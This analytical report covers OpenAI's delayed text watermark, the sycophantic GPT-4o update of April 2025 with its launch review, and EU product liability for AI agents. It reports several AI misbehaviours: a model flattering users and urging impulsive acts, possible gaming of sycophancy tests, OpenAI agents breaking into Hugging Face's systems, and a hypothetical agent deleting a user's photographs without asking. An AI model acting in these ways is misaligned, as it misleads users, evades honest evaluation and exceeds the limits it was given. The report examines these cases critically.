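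OpenAI's staff discussed the watermark again in early June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. The Verge reported in August 2024 that some employees had suggested methods that were "potentially less controversial among users but unproven." The company also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, because it feared for its "credibility as responsible actors" without one.

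### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI responded to the Journal's report the same day by updating *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), a blog post from May. The update confirmed that the method existed and was highly accurate, but gave four reasons for caution.

OpenAI first pointed out that the watermark survived small changes but not thorough rewriting, so people could easily evade detection. This was and remains true of textGrain. But many people who pass off AI text as their own won't bother to rewrite it thoroughly. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most AI-generated content can be identified, and acknowledges that watermarks would have limited use where the stakes are high. A watermark that misses determined cheats could still help a search engine estimate how much of the web is machine-written.

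OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatize people who use AI to write in a language that isn't their first. The detector is no more likely to flag their own writing by mistake than anyone else's, but a correct result can still be unfair. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has ChatGPT translate it into English, the whole translation carries the watermark because ChatGPT chose every English word, even though the argument is the student's own. The detector can't distinguish this essay from one that ChatGPT wrote from a one-line prompt, and a teacher may treat both as cheating.

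OpenAI's third concern was that even a low false-positive rate would produce many false accusations if people checked large volumes of text. It had some experience with false positives from a detector that didn't use a watermark, which it released in January 2023 and withdrew that summer. Digital Trends attributes the withdrawal to a low detection rate and a tendency towards false positives. A watermark makes the false-positive rate easier to control, but a student can still lose a degree because of a rare mistake.

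Finally, OpenAI said it had worked on marking images, video and audio first because they were widely considered riskier than text. That order was reasonable, since a fake photograph of a politician can mislead millions of people within hours. But the higher risk of other media is a weaker explanation for delaying the text watermark, which was already finished.

Stigma and false accusations are mainly reasons not to give everyone a detector. OpenAI could have added the watermark and restricted the detector to researchers, as it later did in the EU. That would have reduced both risks, although teachers would have gained little.

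### Why images were easier to mark

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. These are signed notes in a file's metadata that record which tool made or edited the file. They follow an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers and news organisations also use. A screenshot or a file conversion can remove them, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same May 2024 post that people could strip them out. OpenAI marked its images even though the marks are easy to remove, so ease of removal can't be the whole reason it left text unmarked.

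Signed image credentials and text watermarks differ technically. A cryptographic signature produces practically no false positives, whereas the statistical test for a watermark always produces some. An image file can also carry its credentials when it is shared, but people usually copy text without a file. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was exploring signed metadata for text. By November 2026 it was attaching Content Credentials to exported PDFs, while its solution for ordinary text was a watermark.

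Images also have more room for a hidden signal. A picture may have a million pixels, and tiny changes to their colours are invisible, while a 200-token answer offers at most 200 choices of token. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, and gave the public a free tool for checking both.

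Commercial differences between text and images probably mattered too. Students and employees who submit ChatGPT's writing as their own have a reason to hide its source, and they may be heavy users, while someone who makes a birthday card with ChatGPT has little reason to hide it. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published a survey of how its users feel about marks on images.

Google chose to mark AI-generated text without a law forcing it to. In May 2024, three months before the Journal's report, it announced that SynthID could mark text as well as video. For text, SynthID puts candidate words through several knockout rounds, in which numbers derived from a secret key help decide the winners. By August 2026 Google was marking most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Google may have found the decision easier because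 it earned most of its money from other products and had less to lose if some people stopped using its chatbot.

### What the EU AI Act and other laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. SMARTmania's *OpenAI začne v EU značkovat texty z ChatGPT* ("OpenAI will start marking ChatGPT texts in the EU") attributes the later date to an amendment of the Act. Cybernews gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

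A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content describes how companies can meet the duty. Anthropic signed in July 2026 and says the Code has about 190 signatories. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also signed. The Code doesn't require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. Short outputs may be exempt because they produce either many misses or many false alarms, as in the worked example. But the exemption covers most product reviews and social media posts, where readers might particularly want to know whether a person wrote the text.

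Readers need a detector to read a machine-readable mark. China's 2025 national standard requires visible or audible labels on AI-generated content, including text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). Readers can use a visible label immediately, but anyone can leave it out when they copy the text.

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942), as passed in 2024, requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text, so it adds no legal reason to watermark a ChatGPT essay.

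### Where OpenAI now marks ChatGPT's text

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Its help page from late November lists text watermarks for ChatGPT only in the EU, where they are on by default. Business customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

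The watermark's effectiveness in use is harder to judge. When OpenAI tested it across the EU's 24 official languages, the detection rate for marked texts ranged from 42% in Romanian to 69% in Spanish, at a false-positive rate of 1%. OpenAI then strengthened the signal for the languages below 60%, which improved their results. These rates come from samples OpenAI generated itself, and everyday texts may be shorter or more heavily edited.

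Few people can run OpenAI's detector. OpenAI accepts applications from research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, so teachers can't use it to check essays, and newspapers appear to be excluded too. Anthropic's detector is also in a private preview, but regulators, law enforcement, media and fact-checkers are eligible to use it. Both companies warn that a positive result doesn't show how much of the text the AI wrote. A negative result doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

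### How far the commercial reason explains the delay

The timing suggests the technical weakness was not decisive. OpenAI withheld a watermark in 2024 partly because rewriting could defeat it, then released one with the same weakness in 2026; the law changed in between. As late as September 2026, OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance for customers listed watermarks for images and audio but not for text. The staff proposal to try unproven methods because users might object less also suggests concern about users' reactions.

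However, complying with the law doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI has changed its mind. It still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and it has withheld the detector from the people most likely to use it to accuse others, which is consistent with the concerns it expressed in 2024. The two methods may also differ in accuracy, but they are hard to compare because OpenAI never published full results for the earlier one.

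The commercial and technical reasons are also hard to separate because they have a common cause. Willison argues that when several companies offer capable models, a determined cheat can choose one without a watermark. The company that adds a watermark then loses users and catches fewer cheats. False accusations create a similar overlap, since they would harm innocent users and give them a reason to leave. The published accounts include no document in which OpenAI says the survey settled the matter. Fear of losing users probably contributed to the delay, but how much is unknown.

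A rule that binds every large provider weakens this commercial objection, because users can't avoid the watermark by switching to another major chatbot. The EU's rule has this effect only in the EU. Elsewhere, ChatGPT has no watermark, while Anthropic is applying its own to new Claude models worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, and Google was already marking most of its text. This is the reverse of the situation in OpenAI's 2023 survey, which asked users what they would do if ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival didn't.

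## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and how a launch decision was made

A survey of ChatGPT users gave OpenAI a reason to hold back its text watermark. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because users had reacted favourably to it. Four days after the release began, OpenAI started withdrawing the update because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. A test for this fault had existed since 2022, but OpenAI's launch review didn't include one.

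Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, acknowledges that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Agreeing with a frightened user that the neighbours are spying on them may do far more harm than overpraising a poem.

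### Tests for sycophancy before the update

The risk of sycophancy was well known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in a New York Times report, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that a researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour for ChatGPT to avoid.

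A basic test for sycophancy is easy to build. The tester asks a model to judge the same essay twice, once for a user who claims to have written it and once for a user who claims to dislike it. If the verdict changes, the model is responding to the user rather than the essay. A company can compare a new version of its model with the old one by running 500 such pairs on each, which requires only 1,000 short answers per version.

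Sycophancy is harder to eliminate than to test for. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. A launch test only has to show whether the new version is more sycophantic than the one already in use, so technical immaturity is a poor explanation for not having one.

### How the training favoured flattery

In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

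The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 on user feedback.

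| Weight on user feedback | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer overtakes the honest one between 40% and 50%, although nobody decided that the model should flatter. OpenAI admitted in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how a user felt on reading the answer, so it can't reflect the failure of the business a year later.

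### What the launch review found

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving a new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
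| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it slightly off |

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", as it later put it. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, but afterwards called this the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was putting automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of its experts' judgment.

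OpenAI's statement that no specific launch evaluation tracked sycophancy is credible, because it is an embarrassing admission and fits what Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. They reported that sycophancy tests were still being developed. OpenAI's researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch review. The review did test the model's behaviour more generally, but a flattering model could pass those tests.

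The two accounts differ on whether anyone had identified sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

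Both accounts could be true if a discussion on Slack didn't count as a formal objection. If the employees are right, the people whose job was to judge ChatGPT's tone had recognised the fault, but had only their impression as evidence against the A/B results.

### How OpenAI withdrew the update

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Complaints followed immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

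The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose that update's improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced and also adjusted its system prompt. It later conceded that such adjustments have less effect than changes to training.

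### Return rates as a measure of success

The post-mortems mention usage only briefly, as one of the things an A/B test measures, but the New York Times report gives it a larger role. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. He recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, according to the report, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. Four employees said that people who tried HH were more likely to return daily.

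Staffing may have reinforced this emphasis. As ChatGPT grew, OpenAI hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to keep users on their screens. Such employees know how to run A/B tests and improve retention, skills useful at any company with a consumer product.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company wants to help users thrive, and that it looks at whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return rates are some evidence of usefulness, since people stop using tools that don't help them, but they don't distinguish users who come back for good advice from those who come back for praise. Many benchmarks have a similar limitation, because they give no credit for either a wrong guess or "I don't know".

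### Why the launch review favoured the benefit

The reported facts suggest an organisational explanation. The product team was responsible for usage and could see it change every day. When ChatGPT encouraged someone's delusion, the harm might take weeks to develop, and no team had a metric that showed it. OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

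The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't measure the harm done by the April update, which was available for only a few days. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

An A/B test is also much better at detecting common effects than rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people use each version, and the share who return each day is 50% for the old version and 52% for the new one. That difference is almost three times the typical random variation, so the team will probably notice it.

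Suppose that 0.07% of people using the old version show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI later estimated from a sample of ChatGPT users. If the new version increases this rate by half, about seven people in the old version's test group will show these signs, compared with ten or eleven in the new version's group. Chance could easily produce that difference. To detect the increase as reliably as the change in the return rate, OpenAI would need more than 110,000 people in each group, and someone would have to look for the signs.

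An A/B test might miss a mental health crisis because such crises are rare, but rarity doesn't explain why OpenAI missed flattery that users noticed within two days. This harm fell at least partly to the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, but the team had no measurement of it and no power to stop a launch. OpenAI acknowledged this when it described its review of general behaviour as less robust and less formal than its review of established safety risks.

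### Evidence against the organisational explanation

Some of OpenAI's later decisions suggest that it does not always put usage first. It withdrew HH within days, although the version had apparently done well on return rates. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model, although GPT-5 was less validating and some users found it cold. It then announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who preferred it. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, about 100,000 people by its estimate.

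Other decisions fit the explanation better. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI, according to four employees. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality, after Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

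The April launch may also have been an ordinary misjudgment. OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update, and many companies would have gone ahead if their testers had reported only that something felt slightly off. Records of earlier updates would help to settle the question by showing how often OpenAI had held back versions with good A/B results because its expert testers objected. If it had done so often, the GPT-4o launch would look like an exception, whereas the case for an organisational problem would be much stronger if it had never done so.

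### What OpenAI changed and which tests it still publishes

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy to its launch evaluations, give more weight to expert testing and consider an opt-in trial phase for users to give feedback before a release.

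OpenAI published a sycophancy test within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In an early comparison on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This probably helped reduce sycophancy, but if similar scoring produced both the reward and the published result, the test is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to get good scores rather than to avoid sycophancy.

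Later system cards put more emphasis on users' mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new sets of tests. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers emotional reliance in simulated long conversations but has no sycophancy test in its safety section. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, also tests emotional reliance but lists no sycophancy evaluation.

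OpenAI may still run the test without publishing it. Emotional reliance is a different problem from flattery, since a chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without making the user dependent on it. People outside the company can't tell from these cards whether ChatGPT became more flattering between August 2025 and August 2026.

The August 2026 card describes another launch in which two kinds of evidence conflicted. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of safe responses fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers. The share of unsafe responses therefore tripled. Experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model.

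As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead after another part of the review raised a warning but online results looked better. The resemblance is limited, because this time the online experiments tested for the harm itself and not only for whether users were pleased. OpenAI also published the bad result and committed to investigating why the two tests disagreed.

### Competition and safety work in 2026

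Competition can weaken a launch review even when the right test exists. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic narrowed its commitment to delay potentially catastrophic models. Under the revised policy, Anthropic will delay such models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The commitment therefore lapses when Anthropic believes a rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to skip a delay is strongest.

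One defence of Anthropic's change is that if one company stops and the others carry on, a less careful developer may release the dangerous model anyway. In a related example from Axios, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks. But Anthropic then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so a company that shows restraint doesn't always lose customers. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI companies created this race themselves by resisting laws that would have bound all of them.

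By contrast, OpenAI tightened its safeguards against one risk that summer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it, and paused work that didn't comply with its new safeguards. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Hugging Face could complain publicly about the attack, but a user whom ChatGPT has flattered into a bad decision may never realise that the chatbot played a part.

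## The EU Product Liability Directive and who pays for a missing safeguard

Someone who notices that an AI product has harmed them still needs someone to pay for the damage. The new EU Product Liability Directive makes software companies liable for some of these losses even if nobody was careless, so a company that leaves out a safeguard may have to pay for more of the resulting harm. The directive covers deleted family photographs but not a deleted company database, so its effect on many of the products described so far is limited.

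### What the law covers and when it applies

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. The text prepared for signature, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explains in its recitals (the explanations before the articles of the law) that software includes AI systems and programs that customers use through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive also covers free products, as long as the company supplies them commercially.

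Liability under the Directive is strict. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless.

The new rules cover products that first go on sale or into use from 9 December 2026 onwards. The original wording excluded products launched on that day, but a correction in May 2026 included them.

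Many AI products were already on sale by then, but their developers keep updating them. Under the recitals, a product that is substantially modified by an update counts as newly placed on the market. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary, concludes that later changes may bring older products under the new rules. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a danger. An update that lets a chatbot delete files for the first time could qualify. Anthropic ended approval prompts by default in Claude Code. It is less clear whether that change would qualify, because the company could argue that the product does the same work more safely.

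A directive binds member states, so a consumer generally needs a national law before they can sue a company under the new rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that, with less than four months until the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed such laws. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

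Other countries were running late. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) ("Committee on Civil Affairs says yes to a new product liability act"). Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Because at least four countries had finished and others had not, a consumer's rights in the first months depend partly on where they live.

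### How a court decides whether software is defective

Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular customer hoped for. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people are likely to use it and who it is meant for. An agent sold to beginners may therefore have to be safer than one sold to programmers.

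A product isn't defective merely because a better one is on the market, so a company doesn't become liable just because a rival adds a confirmation prompt. But warnings alone don't protect a company from liability. According to the directive's recitals, listing possible side effects doesn't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. The recitals' example is someone operating a machine, but a user approving their fiftieth request of the day is in a similar position. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

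Proving a defect is difficult when most of the evidence is on the company's servers. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect, which the company can try to disprove, in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage;
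- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

In the last situation, a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

Disclosure could reveal information that companies now keep private, such as internal safety results, which Staufer and colleagues couldn't find for most agents. A&O Shearman explain that German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and software providers that aren't being sued. If a customer sues a start-up over its agent, the court could ask the developer of the underlying model for its test results, although the developer may refuse to reveal trade secrets.

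A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. For software, the relevant period can extend beyond launch for as long as the company can supply updates, so a company that learns of a danger later may lose this defence. Member states may depart from the defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

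### An agent that deletes family photographs

Suppose Clara, who lives in Germany, subscribes to a personal agent launched in January 2027. She asks it to free up space on her laptop, and it permanently deletes a folder of family photographs without asking. She has no backup. A data recovery firm charges her €600 and recovers half of the photographs. By default, rival agents all ask before deleting files.

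Clara's claim for the €600 is strong, because the Directive covers the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes, and its recitals include the cost of recovering that data. The Directive also removes the earlier €500 threshold for property damage, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The photographs she can't recover are harder to value because they have almost no market price. Compensation for her distress depends on German law.

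Clara would argue that the product is defective because people are entitled to expect a household assistant not to erase irreplaceable files on its own initiative. The rivals' prompts help show what the public has come to expect, but she can't rely on them alone. The company might reply that it uses an action classifier instead, and cite Anthropic's experiment, in which a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. That is a respectable defence of the general design, but it is less persuasive when the classifier has failed and the loss is permanent, since the company could also have kept deleted files for 30 days.

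If Clara had asked the agent to sort her photographs by date, deleting them would be an obvious malfunction, and the court would presume a defect. But she asked for more space, so the company can argue that deletion was part of the task and that the agent chose the wrong files. She would then probably have to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases.

If Clara claims that the defect was the missing prompt, the company can dispute causation by arguing that she would have approved the deletion anyway. It could cite research on approval fatigue, which is usually used to criticize prompts. That research applies imperfectly here, because "Delete Family Photos?" is much easier to understand than a shell command. Clara also benefits from a presumption of causation if the damage is typical of the defect. She could avoid the dispute by arguing that the wrongful deletion was itself the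 defect, which would make her likely answer to a prompt irrelevant.

The company would struggle to defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the danger. OpenAI proposed in a 2023 white paper that users authorise irreversible actions, and the rivals' prompts show that other developers had recognised the risk. The availability of a prompt therefore matters more to this defence than to whether the product was defective. The company might also blame Clara for not keeping a backup, since a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. It is uncertain how far German courts would accept that argument from a company whose product she trusted with her files.

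If the agent runs on another company's model, Clara may be able to claim against both the product developer and the model developer. But the model developer has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the product developer usually decides whether to show a prompt.

Small changes in the facts could alter the outcome.

| Change in the facts | Likely effect |
|---|---|
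| The company restores every photograph free of charge | Little or no material loss to compensate |
| The folder also contains invoices from Clara's freelance work | No compensation for the lost invoices |
| Clara had switched the confirmation prompt off | The court may reduce or refuse compensation |
| Hidden instructions on a website caused the deletion | The attacker's role doesn't reduce the company's liability if the product was defective |
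| Clara approved the deletion without reading the prompt | Uncertain, because inattention is foreseeable but may also be her fault |
| The agent was launched in 2025 and hasn't changed substantially | The old rules apply |

### Losses and claimants outside the Directive

Only people can claim compensation, so PocketOS, as a company, would have had no claim for its deleted bookings. Jason Lemkin is a person, but his database of business contacts would also fall outside the law, which excludes data used for professional purposes even if it also has a private use. According to the recitals, this exclusion is meant to avoid too many lawsuits. The law does cover a laptop used for both work and family life.

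The law also excludes pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property or data. The agent that bought an unwanted plane ticket to Japan would create no liability under the Directive, nor would one that overpaid for a hotel. The Directive is therefore a poor explanation for why personal agents ask before making payments, the action they most clearly ask about.

Privacy violations alone don't create liability under the directive, although data protection law may provide compensation. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

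It is less certain whether the directive covers wrong answers, because an AI system is a product but, under the recitals, information is not. A false citation that only wastes a reader's time causes no covered damage in any case. If a chatbot's wrong drug dose injures someone, a court would have to decide whether the chatbot malfunctioned as a product or merely supplied bad information. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could matter for people who suffer a crisis during long conversations with a chatbot, but they would still need to prove that a defect caused the harm.

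A claimant whose loss falls outside the Directive can still sue under other national laws, such as contract and negligence law. Business customers will mostly have to do this, and what they can recover may depend on terms the vendor wrote.

### Contract terms, an airline's chatbot and the AI Act

Vendors' terms often make users responsible for checking an AI system's work. In its general terms from December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate output before relying on it. It also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid over the previous 12 months. Under Article 15 of the Directive, a company can't use such a limit against a consumer with a valid product liability claim. The Directive doesn't give business customers this protection, though other national laws may restrict what the terms can exclude.

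A British Columbia tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, who had no reason to think about an AI vendor's terms, had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information. The tribunal disagreed, found the airline negligent, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

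Air Canada's chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the link didn't protect the airline, because the tribunal didn't accept that a customer should have to check one part of its website against another. The loss was purely financial, so the EU Directive wouldn't cover it. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but this one shows how ordinary negligence law can make a deployer pay for a chatbot's mistake.

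The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements that apply before any harm occurs. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes this as a shift from compensation towards compliance in advance. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a confirmation prompt for every action, and a personal agent that books hotels would not normally count as high-risk.

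Many high-risk AI systems will not have to include a stop control until December 2027, because the EU has postponed that duty. Once it applies, the duty could also help people claim compensation, because a court can presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule. A company might then face both action by a regulator and claims from injured customers over the same missing stop control.

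### Whether insurers will pay for AI losses

Insurance could weaken or strengthen the incentive to add safeguards. A company that can pass all its losses to its insurer has less reason to prevent them, unless the insurer charges more for risky products. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, began offering optional exclusions for losses involving generative AI. If an AI company's insurer adopts an exclusion, the company has to find separate cover or bear those losses itself.

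Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance covers liability for data loss and psychological injury under the new EU Product Liability Directive. The Directive doesn't require AI companies to buy insurance. The German parliament has asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, who can be liable in the manufacturer's place. Compulsory insurance would matter to a consumer whose AI agent comes from a small company abroad.

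An insurer could require backups or approval for irreversible actions as a condition of cover. To price such a policy fairly, it would need to know how often agents cause losses, and nobody has a reliable count.

### Whether liability would make safeguards standard

The argument for liability is that companies will prevent harm if they have to pay for it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes this as a direct financial incentive to build protections before release. In the cost model for self-verification, liability raises the vendor's share of each loss, which can make it worthwhile to include a check the vendor would otherwise omit.

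A company may pay for much less of the harm than it is legally liable for. Suppose an agent destroys files worth €600 to each of 1,000 users. If 5% of them make a claim and half of those claims succeed, the company pays €15,000 towards losses of €600,000, or 2.5%. Collective lawsuits or publicity about the first successful claims could raise that share. But many people will not sue over a lost folder of photographs, even if the burden of proof favours them.

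The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence, which is harder while there are few settled norms for AI safety. If hardly any AI products include a confirmation prompt before deleting files, leaving it out may look like ordinary practice. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

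European politicians disagree about whether the Directive is enough. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which the manufacturer has to pay for. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act can lead to fines, but it doesn't compensate someone like Clara.

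Liability might also encourage companies to add prompts for legal protection, whether or not anyone reads them. A record that the user pressed "approve" might help a company argue that the user was at fault. But this strategy is unreliable under the Directive, because a warning can't make a defective product safe and courts must consider foreseeable inattention. Making deletions reversible protects a company better, and it doesn't depend on the user reading anything. If the company restores the files at no cost to the user, there may be no material loss to compensate.

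The cost to small developers is a more serious objection. A large company can spread legal fees over millions of customers, but one lawsuit might ruin a start-up. The Directive offers limited relief by letting a manufacturer agree not to reclaim compensation from a small company whose software it uses as a component. However, the injured person can still sue the software company, and a manufacturer with more bargaining power can refuse to agree.

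Evidence from medical implants suggests that a supplier's liability risk can affect the companies it supplies. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a surge in liability risk for US suppliers of the polymers used in implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own polymer patenting did not change significantly. Model developers might similarly refuse to supply small companies whose agents can delete files or control accounts. The comparison is limited because an agent developer can often switch to another model. The fall in innovation also doesn't show whether the lost products would have been safe.
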